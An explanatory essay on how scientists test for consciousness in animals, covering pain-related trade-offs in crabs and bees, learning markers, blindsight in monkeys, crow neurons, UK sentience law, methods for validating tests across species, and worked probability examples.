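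The simplest explanation that doesn't involve feelings is that the bee's brain stores a value for each colour, raises it for sugar, lowers it for heat, and directs the bee to the colour with the highest value. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* offers a similar explanation for other experiments, in which an unexpected drop of sugar made bumblebees more ready to approach an ambiguous option. The sugar may have made the bees more motivated to feed without making them happier. Gibbons and colleagues accept that their result is "not a formal proof" of pain.

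### Learning across a gap

Trace conditioning became a candidate marker of consciousness because of blinking experiments on people. In these experiments, a tone usually predicts a puff of air to the eye. If the tone is still playing when the air arrives, people can learn to blink at the tone without being aware of the connection. In trace conditioning, there is a gap between the tone and the air, and only people who are aware of both, and of the interval, learn to blink. Andrew Crump describes this contrast in *How Should We Study Animal Consciousness Scientifically?* (Birch, Broom and colleagues, 2022), a collection of short essays. Browning and Veit add that people whose memory is impaired by damage to the hippocampus can't learn across the gap, and that nobody learns if experimenters mask the first stimulus.

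*Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* reports that fruit flies can also learn across a gap. They can learn to avoid a smell after a single pairing with electric shocks, and remember it 24 hours later. Someone who takes the human result at face value should think flies are more likely to be conscious because they can learn across a gap. But flies might bridge the gap differently, for example if some of their neurons kept firing after the smell had gone.

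It can be difficult even to establish that an animal has learned an association. Researchers often show a cuttlefish a prawn inside a glass tube. The cuttlefish attacks, hits the glass and soon gives up. It may have learned that attacking doesn't work, or it may have become *habituated*, meaning that it responds less to something after repeated exposure. Habituated animals usually start responding again after something new happens. In three experiments, researchers interrupted the task with a crab or a flashing light, and the cuttlefish did not resume their attacks. But the groups contained only 7 to 13 animals, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest recovery in attacks. A later study with two groups of seven also found no recovery, which slightly strengthens the evidence against habituation.

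Ginsburg and Jablonka propose *unlimited associative learning*, an animal's open-ended ability to learn about itself and its surroundings, as a marker of consciousness. It involves several abilities that they think belong together, rather than one kind of learning. These include trace conditioning and *second-order conditioning*, in which an animal learns that one signal predicts another, which in turn predicts food or harm. Ginsburg and Jablonka think an animal capable of unlimited associative learning is probably conscious, but they don't rule out consciousness in animals without it.

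This restriction is sensible, since babies feel pain no matter how badly they do on tests. But it also means that no result could count against an animal, so the marker can only add species to the list.

In the same collection of essays, Marta Halina, David Harrison and Colin Klein object that the abilities might be a "clutter" rather than a true cluster. Most cars have an engine, headlights and a radio, but someone who finds a radio in an unfamiliar machine has learned very little about whether it can move. Similarly, animals that have to find food in a changing world might evolve several kinds of learning because each is useful, whether or not the animals are conscious. Halina and colleagues think researchers need at least a provisional account of the brain mechanisms behind consciousness to tell a clutter from a cluster. That would help, but researchers would again have to rely mainly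 on humans to develop the account.

### Monkeys that say they saw nothing

In the experiments described so far, an animal shows an ability and the researcher infers experience. Researchers who study *dissociations* instead look for cases where an animal uses a stimulus but reports that it wasn't there.

After damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, some people can locate stimuli they say they can't see. This is called blindsight. In 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig reported the same pattern in monkeys with similar damage. The monkeys could locate stimuli in the affected part of their visual field, but when they could also signal that there had been no stimulus, they gave that answer for stimuli they were able to locate.

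The neuroscientist Victor Lamme argues in *How Should We Study Animal Consciousness Scientifically?* that these monkeys lost conscious vision, as human patients do. In people, conscious vision depends on a pathway from the primary visual cortex to the temporal lobe, while blindsight depends on another pathway that bypasses the damage. Monkeys have both pathways, and the same damage affects their behaviour in the same way. Lamme says that denying they lost an experience would require believing in "a mysterious extra ingredient that animals don't have".

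A sceptic can offer a less mysterious explanation. The monkeys had been trained to give one response to a stimulus and another when none appeared. Signals that travel by the bypass may be weaker than normal ones, or different in kind, and so more like the signals from a blank screen. A monkey could then sort them as "blank" without ever having had a visual experience to lose. Lamme's explanation is still much better for monkeys, because the sceptic has to explain why damage to the same area produces the same odd combination in humans and monkeys, two closely related species, when we know that it removes an experience in humans.

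Ben-Haim and colleagues studied healthy monkeys, using a task that the critical review *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* describes. A monkey earned a reward by looking at a circle that appeared on the left or right of a screen. Just before the circle appeared, a square was shown on the opposite side for either 17 or 400 milliseconds.

| | What the monkeys did | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
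| Long cue (400 ms) | Used the square to predict that the circle would appear on the other side | Faster than with no cue |
| Short cue (17 ms) | Shifted attention towards the square by reflex | Slower |

People show the same reversal, and experimenters can ask them whether they were aware of the cue. The advantage of this design is that the short and long cues have opposite effects. If both had helped the monkeys, the long cue more than the short one, a single process that worked better with more information could have explained both results. Such a process can't easily explain why the short cue hindered them.

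Two processes could, however, and neither has to be conscious. One might be a fast reflex that pulls attention towards anything new. The other might be a slower learned rule, "look the other way", that needs more than 17 thousandths of a second of input to start. The long cue lasted more than 20 times as long as the short one, so it gave any slow process far more input.

Crump suggests combining several of these methods on one species. Researchers would first train an animal to report whether a stimulus was present, and find stimuli that it reports as absent but can still use. They would then check whether the animal fails to learn from these stimuli in the ways that people can learn only when aware, but still learns from them in other ways. They could run a similar test with illusions. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal lines seem to differ in length when they lie between converging lines,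 but only if people see the converging lines consciously. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks bigger when small circles surround it, even if people don't see the small circles consciously. If an animal still showed the Ebbinghaus illusion but not the Ponzo illusion when it reported the surrounding shapes as absent, it would share a very specific pattern with us.

An animal could show one of these effects for unrelated reasons, but the whole pattern would be much harder to explain that way. Crump acknowledges that nobody yet has evidence this strong, especially for the more controversial species.

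### Neurons that follow the crow's report

Some scientists have doubted that an animal can have conscious experience without a neocortex. Birds don't have one, but Birch and colleagues note that they have a structure that has similar connections and is arranged in clusters rather than layers. In *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (2020), Andreas Nieder and colleagues investigated whether neurons in this structure behave like those associated with conscious vision in primates.

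Researchers trained two crows to report whether they had seen a stimulus, which was sometimes so faint that the birds noticed it on some trials and missed it on others. After a delay, a coloured signal indicated whether the crow should answer "yes" by moving its head or by keeping still. During the delay, the crow knew what it had seen but not how to answer, so its brain activity then couldn't be preparation for a movement.

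Early in the trial, the crow's neurons responded mainly to the strength of the stimulus, but later their activity corresponded to what the crow was going to report. When the crow reported a faint stimulus on one trial but not on another, the later activity tended to differ between the two trials, even though the stimulus was the same.

This suggests that a brain without a neocortex can do something that had been linked to consciousness in primates. But the crow also had to remember its decision about whether a stimulus was present until the signal came. Neurons storing that decision would follow the report in the same way, and even a crow with no experience would need to store it. Faint stimuli also have the problem that Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues identified in human experiments, so the later activity could reflect extra processing rather than experience.

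### What each kind of evidence can exclude

| Evidence | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pain-related behaviour | A reflex, or a process confined to the limb | Whether a brain that weighs harm also feels it |
| Learning | Habituation and, in trace conditioning, a simple response to two things happening together | Whether other species need awareness to learn this way, as people do |
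| Dissociation | That the animal reports every stimulus it can use | Whether the report depends on experience or on the kind of signal |
| Neural activity | That the neurons only follow the stimulus or prepare a movement | Whether they carry an experience or a stored decision |

An animal whose brain processed an injury more thoroughly would tend the wound more, make better trade-offs and learn better, whether or not the injury hurt. So experiments on pain-related behaviour and learning can't distinguish experience from good processing, and neither can the crow experiment, for the reason just given.

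Dissociation experiments do better because they are designed to change the report while preserving the useful processing. A monkey with blindsight can locate a stimulus even when it reports that nothing is there, so the report can't be due to a failure to process the stimulus well enough to use it. The processing isn't perfectly matched to normal vision, since damaged vision is usually worse in some respects. Ben-Haim's experiment is weaker on this point because the short and long cues clearly received different amounts of processing, but its strength is that the two cues had opposite effects.

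These designs have practical limits too. The blindsight experiments need an animal that can learn to report what it sees, and nobody has taught a hermit crab to do this. They also test vision, whereas the law is mostly about pain. Browning and Birch, in *Animal sentience*, describe finding better ways to separate conscious from unconscious *feelings* as a key priority. This may be much harder than it is for vision. An experimenter can hide a picture by showing it very briefly, but it isn't obvious how to injure an animal so that it reacts normally without feeling the injury.

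### The worm that passes

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has fewer than 350 neurons, and most people assume it isn't conscious. Kristin Andrews, who proposes assuming that all animals are conscious, applied the 2021 review's criteria to the worm. According to Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, she concluded that there is "substantial evidence" that it is sentient, the same grade hermit crabs received. Gibbons and colleagues cite an earlier study of how these worms choose between conflicting alternatives as another example of an invertebrate making trade-offs.

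It seems that anyone who uses such criteria must then accept that the worm is conscious, drop the criteria it meets, or abandon the method of looking for markers.

Andrews doesn't think markers can tell us which animals are conscious, because she expects researchers to eventually find them in every animal. Researchers use well-established markers to find new ones, and this can lead them to markers in species very distantly related to humans. For example, oxytocin is involved in human social bonding, and the worm has a related chemical that affects its learning and mating. Andrews also argues that there are no good negative markers, because we don't know enough about consciousness to say that having too few neurons, or no central nervous system, rules it out.

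One reply is that accepting the worm's grade doesn't mean accepting that the worm is conscious. The grades were meant to tell lawmakers when the evidence is good enough to consider protection, and meeting three of eight criteria is far from proof. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and Schnell, 2025) gives a new argument for using such thresholds, but also suggests changes that would produce fewer false positives. This reply works for the law, but anyone who took "substantial evidence" to mean that hermit crabs probably feel pain must now say the same about the worm or explain the difference.

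Researchers could also tighten the criteria, as Schnell and colleagues have already done for learning. In 2021 any learned association with harm could count, but their update requires more sophisticated kinds, such as trace conditioning. If they had made this change only because they found worms implausible candidates, they would have been choosing the test to fit their intuitions, much as some critics seemed to do when a fish passed the mirror test. But their reason was that people appear to learn simple associations without awareness. A change is much easier to defend when, as here, the evidence for it doesn't come from the animal it excludes.

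A third possibility is to keep the markers but give them less weight. The observer in the earlier example became about 99% sure that a crab was conscious after assuming that only 1% of nonconscious creatures make trade-offs. If they are sure that the worm feels nothing, they have to admit that trade-offs are easier to make without feeling than they had thought, and might raise the 1% to 30%. Their probability that the crab is conscious then falls to 75%.

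Andrews could correctly object that this observer has assumed the worm isn't conscious. Someone who thought the worm might well be conscious would have less reason to lower the crab's figure. The worm's behaviour doesn't settle which view is right, but a person who dismisses the worm can't treat the same behaviour in crabs as strong evidence unless they can point to a relevant difference between the two animals.

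ScienceBlog's *Researchers outline new approach for better understanding animal consciousness* reports that Andrews, Birch and the philosopher Jeff Sebo agree that a marker's strength depends on context. Their example is language, which is good evidence of some conscious thoughts in humans but not, by itself, in a language model. Similarly, a trade-off made by a small, well-understood circuit may be weaker evidence than one that draws on memory and several senses, as the bees' choices seemed to. But a circuit's size matters only if consciousness needs a larger one, and nobody knows whether it does.

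Dropping the method would be the most drastic response. Andrews would keep markers, but would assume that all animals are conscious and use markers to study *how* they are conscious. It is hard to see why markers should work better for this. If avoiding heat doesn't show that a worm feels anything, we can use it to learn what the worm feels only by first assuming that it feels something.

Her claim that every animal will eventually pass is also too strong. Birch and colleagues found that jellyfish and sea anemones do not convincingly meet any of the eight criteria, although a few studies suggest that anemones can learn by association. They would call sentience "unlikely" in an animal if good research had shown the other signs to be absent. Andrews would reply that we aren't entitled to treat missing markers as evidence against consciousness. She is right that a single missing marker shows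 little. But if conscious animals usually have several markers, finding none after a thorough search should make consciousness at least somewhat less likely.

### From criteria to law

In 1993, long before the 2021 review, Britain extended its law on animal experiments to an invertebrate, the common octopus. The chairman of the government's advisory committee admitted that the evidence was too weak to be certain that octopuses could suffer, but wanted to give them the benefit of the doubt. Britain added other cephalopods in 2012.

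Birch and colleagues recommended that welfare law cover all cephalopods and all decapods, including those that met only one or two criteria, and argued that this would be consistent with how the law treats vertebrates. Few mammal species have been studied for sentience, and much of the evidence comes from laboratory rats, yet nobody demands a separate study of each mouse species. The comparison is fair up to a point, but prawns and crabs are more distantly related than it may suggest, so generalising from one to the other is less certain.

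The government widened its bill because of their findings, and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises both groups as sentient. *Animal sentience* cites an estimate that farms raise at least 250 billion decapods a year, and fishing boats probably catch many more.

But recognition under the 2022 Act doesn't bring an animal under Britain's other welfare laws, as Veit (2026), in *Breaking News*, explains:

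| Law | Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | Crabs, lobsters and shrimps |
|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Covered | Covered |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Covered | Not covered |
| Rules on welfare at the time of killing | Not listed as covered | Covered |

A scientist therefore needs permission under the 1986 Act for a painful experiment on an octopus but not for the same experiment on a crab. The evidence of sentience is somewhat better for octopuses, but Birch and colleagues described the gap as "not vast", and it is hard to see how it could justify this difference in legal protection.

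The government's Animal Sentience Committee pointed out these inconsistencies in January 2026. On 26 November, 126 academics and professionals, including Veit, published an open letter to ministers supporting the committee. They asked the government to make the laws consistent and to set up a clear process for deciding when new evidence should lead to a formal review of an animal's status. Ministers can already add animals to the 2022 Act, but they have no set procedure for when to consider doing so. The signatories are particularly concerned about insects, which companies now farm for food and animal feed.

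A set rule for when to review an animal could reduce bias in which animals get reviewed. The government asked for the 2021 review because people were already debating octopuses and crabs, and Birch and colleagues note that these animals were chosen because they seemed plausible candidates. An animal that nobody considers plausible may never get a review, so nobody collects the evidence that might change people's minds. If a fixed amount of new research triggered a review, an insect's chances of getting one would depend less on whether people found it appealing, though they would still depend on whether anyone had studied it.

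The letter requests a process but doesn't specify a standard of evidence. Ministers would have to decide, for example, whether meeting five of eight criteria is enough to protect an insect, and whether an animal should lose protection if later research weakens the case for it. The octopus has already dropped from seven criteria to six because the reviewers who assessed it found a gap in one experiment. They recommend protection at five, so the octopus still qualifies, but an animal that had met only five would have fallen below the threshold.

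## What must a criterion show before it is trusted in another species?

Ministers who want to set a standard for insects have to decide how many criteria an insect must meet, and consider whether meeting a criterion means the same thing in a bee as in a person. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for this, describing any test for consciousness by four properties. The table applies these properties to a test for patients who make no outward response. Doctors ask the patient to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home, and use a scanner to see whether the brain activity resembles that of healthy people imagining the same thing.

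| Property | What it means | The tennis test, in patients |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Which creatures the test is for | People with severe brain injuries |
| Specificity | How rarely nonconscious creatures pass | Assumed to be high |
| Sensitivity | How often conscious creatures pass | Probably lower, because a conscious patient may not hear or understand |
| Rational confidence | How good the reasons are for those two estimates | Fairly good, because doctors already treat following commands as a sign of consciousness |

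A test's sensitivity and specificity can differ greatly between populations. Many AI systems follow commands easily, so a command-following test might have high sensitivity but low specificity for them. Researchers therefore can't assume that figures measured in humans apply to crabs. They also can't measure the test's specificity in crabs directly, because they would already have to know which crabs are nonconscious, so they need some other reason to trust it.

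### Borrowing trust from an accepted test

The tennis test is easiest to defend as a version of a test that doctors already use. If squeezing a hand on request is evidence that a patient is conscious, imagining tennis on request should be too.

This argument works well for patients, but only where the older test works. In *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, Bayne and Shea make a similar objection to accepting new measures on the grounds that they correlate with familiar signs such as verbal report. Newborn babies can't report anything, so there is nothing for a new measure to correlate with. And a measure accepted only because it agrees with the old signs can never show that one of them was wrong.

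### Measuring something else instead

Another option is to replace consciousness with something easier to measure. In 2017 Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider argued that the word covers three different things: wakefulness, the global availability of information, and metacognition. They set wakefulness aside and counted a creature as conscious if it had either of the other two.

Drawing clearer distinctions has helped science progress before. People didn't clearly distinguish heat from temperature until the chemist Joseph Black did so in the eighteenth century. Altman (2015), in *Decentering Anthropocentrisms*, recommends something similar for animals. Researchers would identify the internal states that connect a stimulus to a response and compare species by what those states do, without using words made for humans, like "desire". They could then compare a crab with an octopus without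 arguing about what either feels.

Bayne and Shea agree that "consciousness" may need to be split into separate concepts. But heat and temperature together account for what people had been trying to explain, and nobody has shown that availability and metacognition do the same for consciousness. Someone who learned how widely information about a shock travels in a crab's nervous system would still want to know whether the shock hurts. The replacements are also harder to measure than they sound, because nobody has defined global availability precisely enough to say what to look for in a crab.

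### Starting from a theory

Researchers could use a theory of what consciousness depends on to decide what to look for in any animal, and when to disregard the familiar signs. *Global workspace theory*, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a system that shares it widely among other processes in the brain. *Integrated information theory*, a more mathematical rival, inspired a test in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the electrical response is.

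The obvious difficulty is that researchers don't agree on a theory of consciousness. Bayne and colleagues put the number of serious candidates at 22 or more, and it seems to be growing.

Even if researchers agreed on one theory of consciousness, it might not settle which animals are conscious. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, uses the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example of a garden snail, in which information travels widely through the central nervous system and coordinates the snail's behaviour. Workspace theorists set out to explain which of a person's mental states are conscious, so they never had to say how widely information must be shared for a snail to be conscious.

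Other theories have the opposite gap. Bjorn Merker holds that a creature is conscious if it has a model of itself that combines its bodily needs with information about its surroundings. Insects probably meet this criterion, but it doesn't settle which of a creature's perceptions are conscious.

Testing a theory of consciousness on animals also risks circular reasoning, because researchers would already need to know which animals are conscious, which is what they wanted to use the theory to find out. They could instead test it only on people who can report their experience, but they would then need a further reason to apply it to snails. McKilliam adds that researchers faced with an uncertain result will often interpret it by the theory they already prefer. This is reasonable for each researcher, but it could push supporters of rival theories further apart.

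A test can become more trustworthy than the theory that inspired it. According to Negro and Mudrik, in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, the magnetic pulse test predicts extremely well which patients with disorders of consciousness will recover, so even people who reject the theory behind it, integrated information theory, can use it. Recovery is a useful outside check, although it doesn't prove that the patient was conscious during the test. The test can't be checked this way in crabs, because they will never be able to talk.

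### Looking for what the signs have in common

Bayne and Shea illustrate their preferred strategy with hepatitis. Doctors once diagnosed it from signs such as yellow skin, fever and the feel of the abdomen. Investigators studied which signs and circumstances went together, and distinguished a form that spread in outbreaks from one that took longer to develop and had no obvious chain of transmission. They later linked the slower form to blood transfusions, and eventually found that different viruses were responsible. Doctors can now test for the viruses and use the results to correct a diagnosis based on symptoms.

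Each type of viral hepatitis is a *natural kind*, a group whose members resemble one another for a reason that doesn't depend on how people classify them. If consciousness is a natural kind, researchers can study it the same way. They would start with things that seem to accompany consciousness in people, such as verbal report, deliberate control of behaviour and certain kinds of learning. If these come and go together, a single process may be producing them, and researchers can look for it.

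McKilliam describes how this might work for fish. When people are aware of a stimulus, they can override a response it would otherwise trigger, and they quickly notice when a learned pattern no longer holds. If fish could do both, but lost both abilities when experimenters masked the stimulus, McKilliam would regard this as compelling evidence that fish process information in the way that feels like something in humans.

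Researchers who start with humans may find only what is peculiar to humans. Bayne and Shea respond to this worry by comparing consciousness to nitrogen, which people had only ever encountered as a gas. Once chemists understood why it was a gas, they could see that it could be a liquid at other temperatures and pressures. Similarly, understanding how consciousness produces its signs might show which of them an animal could lack and still be conscious. Bayne and Shea admit that researchers might instead learn to diagnose consciousness in mammals and still have little idea what to say about crustaceans.

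The strategy also partly answers Browning and Veit, who objected to treating unconscious processes in people as a guide to nonconscious creatures. Once researchers had found the process behind the signs, they could look for it directly in a crab. But because they would have found it by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people, they would still be assuming that whatever distinguishes those states also distinguishes creatures that feel something from creatures that feel nothing.

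There may be no such kind. The signs might not cluster at all, or they might cluster for several unrelated reasons. Bayne and Shea think the question is open and that the way to answer it is to try the strategy.

### How thermometers corrected the sense of touch

If researchers have to begin with the familiar signs, the history of temperature suggests how they could end up with something better. People first judged temperature by touch. Experimenters then noticed that fluids in glass vials expanded when things felt hotter, and the best explanation was that temperature caused both the feeling and the expansion. This allowed them to measure the temperature of boiling water, which nobody could safely touch, and eventually to trust the thermometer when it disagreed with their hands. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*, in which each stage of knowledge builds on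 the one before, even though none has a secure foundation.

Bayne and colleagues propose doing the same for consciousness. Researchers would first try several tests on adults who can report their experience, and put more trust in the tests that agree. They would then use these tests on a neighbouring group, such as patients with brain injuries, and add others that suit that group. If one test stopped agreeing with the rest, researchers would trust it less, even in healthy adults. They would use the revised set of tests on the next group, and so on outwards, updating their theories as they went.

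This depends on deciding which subjects count as close to human adults. A newborn baby is much closer by ancestry than an octopus is, but an adult octopus may be closer in some of its abilities. Bayne and colleagues hope that research will eventually show which kind of closeness matters.

The comparison with thermometers has another weakness. Experimenters could touch many of the things whose temperature they measured, so they could often compare the thermometer's reading with what they felt. Researchers can do something similar with sleeping adults, who can sometimes describe a dream when they wake up. Babies and crabs can't describe their experiences, so researchers can compare the tests only with one another.

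McKilliam doubts that the method will work as well for consciousness as it did for temperature, because temperature was a single phenomenon. Several real phenomena are closely related to consciousness, including global availability, self-monitoring and perceptual processing, and each may have its own cluster of signs. Researchers who start with different assumptions should find the same phenomenon if there is only one, but if there are several, a small difference in those assumptions can determine which one they find.

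McKilliam illustrates this with Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses zero. You guess a value, draw a straight line that touches the curve at that point, and use the place where the line crosses zero as your next guess. For the curve *x*² − 4, a first guess of 1 leads to 2.5, then 2.05, then 2.0006, approaching 2. A first guess of −1 leads to −2 in the same way. Two people who started from these guesses would both have done the sums correctly, and further work would only make each more confident of a different answer.

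Blindsight shows how this could happen with consciousness. Researchers who trust what the patients say conclude that their perception is unconscious. The philosopher Ian Phillips puts more weight on the patients' performance and argues that they do see, but so poorly that they are reluctant to say so. Researchers who prioritize reports may end up identifying consciousness with self-monitoring, while those who prioritize performance may identify it with perceptual processing. If crabs have perceptual processing but no self-monitoring, the two groups would disagree about whether crabs are conscious.

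Bayne and Shea partly answer this by pointing out that researchers already agree on many of the signs, and that everyone following the method would keep adding new ones, so people who started with different signs should converge on the same kind. This is persuasive if only one kind fits those signs closely. McKilliam suspects that there may be several, but tentatively suggests that researchers agree more than they appear to about starting from people's reports.

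### The broken pattern of tones

A brain response called the *global effect* shows how hard it can be to apply a criterion even slightly beyond healthy adults. In a typical experiment, people hear groups of five tones, and in most groups the fifth tone differs from the other four. The brain reacts to this change even when the person is unconscious. Occasionally, all five tones are the same, which breaks the larger pattern. People who have noticed that pattern then show an additional response, the global effect, about 300 milliseconds or more after the last tone. To produce it, the brain has to keep track of the groups over several seconds.

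In healthy adults, the test seems to track awareness. *Conscious processing of auditory regularities induces a pupil dilation* reports that breaking the pattern made people's pupils widen, but only if they could say what the pattern was. Among patients, *Prognostication after cardiac arrest* reports that close to 100% of positive results come from conscious people. A negative result means much less, because even healthy people stop showing the effect when distracted.

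In *Neural detection of complex sound sequences in the absence of consciousness* (2015), Tzovara, Simonin and colleagues looked for the effect in 24 patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest. They recorded each patient's brain responses twice, first during cooling and sedation and again after rewarming. A computer program could distinguish responses to normal groups of sounds from responses to groups that broke the pattern in 10 of the 24 patients, including five during cooling and sedation. It could also do so in four of 11 healthy people doing a task and two of 10 who only listened.

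The patients had two chances to pass, so comparing recordings is fairer. The program succeeded in 12 of 48 recordings from patients (25%) and two of 10 from healthy people who only listened (20%). On these figures, passing would be no evidence of consciousness. But the samples are small, and the program could use any difference between the responses, not only the late one that earlier researchers had studied. Tzovara and colleagues also changed the length of the tones instead of their pitch, and tested patients much sooner after the coma began than most earlier researchers had.

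In *Complex auditory regularity processing across levels of consciousness in coma*, Pelentritou, Cataldi and colleagues (2024) plan a larger study of 30 patients and 15 healthy people, and publish their predictions before collecting the data. They expect to find the effect in unconscious patients, and more strongly in patients with better scores on a clinical scale of consciousness. If both predictions are correct, the effect may indicate how well an injured brain is working, whether or not the patient is conscious.

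Newborns and three-month-old babies show a similar response to broken patterns, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. *Consciousness in the cradle* (2023) combines this with evidence about attention, brain networks and the senses, and concludes that consciousness is probably in place early in infancy. But Bayne, who has relied on the global effect himself, acknowledges in The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots* that a response marking consciousness in adults might not mark it in infants.

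A baby's brain may detect the pattern differently from an adult's, as in Ginsburg and Jablonka's example of animals that find food unconsciously when young and consciously as adults.

Researchers also can't repeat in babies the checks that supported the marker in adults. Babies can't say whether they noticed the pattern, and those younger than about six or seven months don't show the usual effects of masking.

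Bayne and Shea think babies and adults are unlikely to produce consciousness by different mechanisms. This is plausible, and it is a good reason to look for the adult mechanism in babies once somebody has found it. It is a weaker reason to trust any particular adult sign until then, since babies in pain don't show every feature of adult pain. This is little reason to doubt that babies are conscious, because the case for that doesn't depend on how they respond to tones. But if we need this much support to apply an adult marker to babies of our own species, we need more to apply it to monkeys, which also respond to broken patterns, and far more to apply it to bees.

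### When a marker is copied

Bayne notes that fluent speech is one of the most trustworthy signs of consciousness in humans, but that few people trust it in large language models. The two views are consistent, because a model that learned from human writing would produce sentences about pain whether or not it felt any.

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a control for this. Developers would train an isolated AI on material that never discusses consciousness, then see whether it speculated about consciousness anyway. If it did, copying would be a much less likely explanation, though someone would have to check that no hints remained in, say, novels or medical advice. A negative result would show very little, since most conscious creatures presumably never speculate about consciousness. Negro and Mudrik describe the test as hypothetical for now.

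Animals can also show a sign of consciousness because people trained them to. If a parrot has learned to say "ouch" for a peanut, the word is no evidence of pain. Nobody trained hermit crabs to make trade-offs, so training is a poor reason to dismiss their behaviour. But how an animal came to show a marker still matters. For crabs, the question is whether evolution could have produced the same trade-offs without pain, simply because they were useful.

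### A checklist

These cases suggest what to ask of a test before trusting it in another species.

1. Does it state its target? A pass might be evidence of pain, of some experience or other, or only of an ability that often goes with experience. If researchers don't specify which, readers may treat evidence of one as evidence of another, as people do when they take the mirror test to show how much an animal can suffer.

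2. Did the researchers fix their predictions in advance? Otherwise they can find a favourable reading for almost any result. Slow learning in chimpanzees and fast learning in wrasses both ended up as evidence of self-recognition.

3. Did they score it blind? Expectations can affect even simple counts. Tzovara and colleagues analysed half of their patients without knowing who had survived, so their hopes for a useful test couldn't influence those results.

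4. Did they include controls that ought to fail? The octopus experiment lacked one, a group given acid and then salt water instead of the drug. For a test of consciousness in general, the controls might be patients in a deep coma or a simple machine. Nobody can be certain that these feel nothing, but if they pass as often as healthy adults do, the test isn't telling us much.

5. Could any result count against consciousness? If passing makes consciousness more likely, failing has to make it at least slightly less likely. Researchers should estimate beforehand how often a conscious animal would fail because it was distracted, couldn't hear the tones or didn't care about the reward.

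6. Do the markers rest on independent assumptions? Bayne and colleagues want tests checked against one another because different tests are less likely to make the same mistakes. Three learning tasks that all come from experiments on human awareness could easily make the same one.

7. Does it state which species it covers, and why? A mercury thermometer is no use in a kiln hot enough to boil mercury, however accurate it is in a kitchen. A marker that depends on the layers of the mammalian cortex is no use for an octopus.

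An observer's intuitions can still affect the answers. Negro and Mudrik suggest relying on intuition only in obvious cases, such as healthy adults and socks, and giving it almost no weight where people disagree. That would stop someone from rejecting a test just because a worm passed it. However, socks, like stones, don't help researchers choose between tests.

### What three markers are worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the independence of markers matters. Suppose a marker appears in 95% of conscious creatures and 40% of nonconscious ones. Finding it in an animal should multiply the odds that the animal is conscious by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4.

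If the observer starts with a probability of 0.20, or odds of 0.25, the marker raises the odds to about 0.59, a probability of 0.37. If the animal also shows two more markers that are just as good, and all three are independent, the observer multiplies the starting odds by about 2.4 three times, which gives a probability of 0.77. Independent here means that nonconscious creatures with one marker are no more likely than other nonconscious creatures to have another, and that the same is true among conscious creatures.

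Now suppose all three markers rest on the assumption that a task that requires awareness in people also requires it in other animals. If the assumption is wrong, a nonconscious creature that shows one marker will probably show the others. Say 90% of nonconscious creatures with the first marker also have the second, and 90% of those have the third, while the figure for conscious creatures is still 95%. Each extra marker then multiplies the odds that the creature is conscious by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

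| Starting probability | After one marker | After three independent markers | After three that share an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

An observer who ignored the shared assumption would think the animal was probably conscious, when the evidence supported a probability of only 0.40. In the second row, a sceptic who started at 0.02 could accept the same evidence, treat the markers as independent, and still think the animal was probably not conscious.

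Very few of the numbers in this calculation could come from an experiment:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Whether the animal shows the marker | Measured |
| How common the marker is among conscious creatures (95%) | Measured in adult humans, assumed for other species |
| How common it is among nonconscious creatures (40%) | Intuition |
| The starting probability | Intuition, informed by anatomy and ancestry |
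| Whether the markers are independent | Mostly intuition |

Researchers could measure how often the three markers occur together across many species, which would help a little with the last input. But the markers might occur together either because consciousness produces all of them or because the same kind of nonconscious processing does.

As with the crab's trade-offs, much depends on the guess about how often nonconscious creatures would show a marker. If it were 80% instead of 40%, three independent markers would raise the first observer's probability only from 0.20 to 0.30. Bayne and colleagues recognise that such numbers are hard to choose, but value the calculation because people must state their assumptions to do it. This is useful as long as people report the whole range and not just the figure they like.

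If 95% of conscious creatures and 40% of nonconscious ones pass a test for the marker, failing it lowers the probability that an animal is conscious from 0.20 to about 0.02, a much bigger change in the odds than passing would make. But this holds only if the 95% figure applies to the animal's species. If only half of the species' conscious members would pass, perhaps because the task requires good hearing, and the 40% figure stays the same, failing lowers the probability only to 0.17.

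A laboratory that already has three learning tasks of this kind would gain very little from a fourth. If the tasks share their main assumption, success on the fourth would raise the first observer's estimate only from 0.40 to 0.41. The laboratory would learn more by testing the assumption or looking for a marker that doesn't depend on it.

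## Can species be compared on a common scale?

Suppose researchers had good reason to trust a marker of consciousness in both chickens and trout, and both species showed it. A government choosing between better henhouses and better fish farms would still want to know which animals have richer experiences, and how much a crowded hen suffers compared with a crowded trout. Ranking the richness of their experiences requires stronger measurement than detecting consciousness, and comparing how much they suffer requires stronger measurement still.

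| Question | What researchers would need |
|---|---|
| Are hens and trout both conscious? | A sign that separates conscious from nonconscious creatures in both species |
| Which of them sees in finer detail? | An order from less to more that holds across both species |
| How much more does one suffer than the other? | Units of suffering that are the same size in both species and, for a claim like "twice as much", a zero that means no suffering |

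Ratios depend on where a scale's zero is set. A day at 20 °C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10 °C, because 0 °C is only the freezing point of water.

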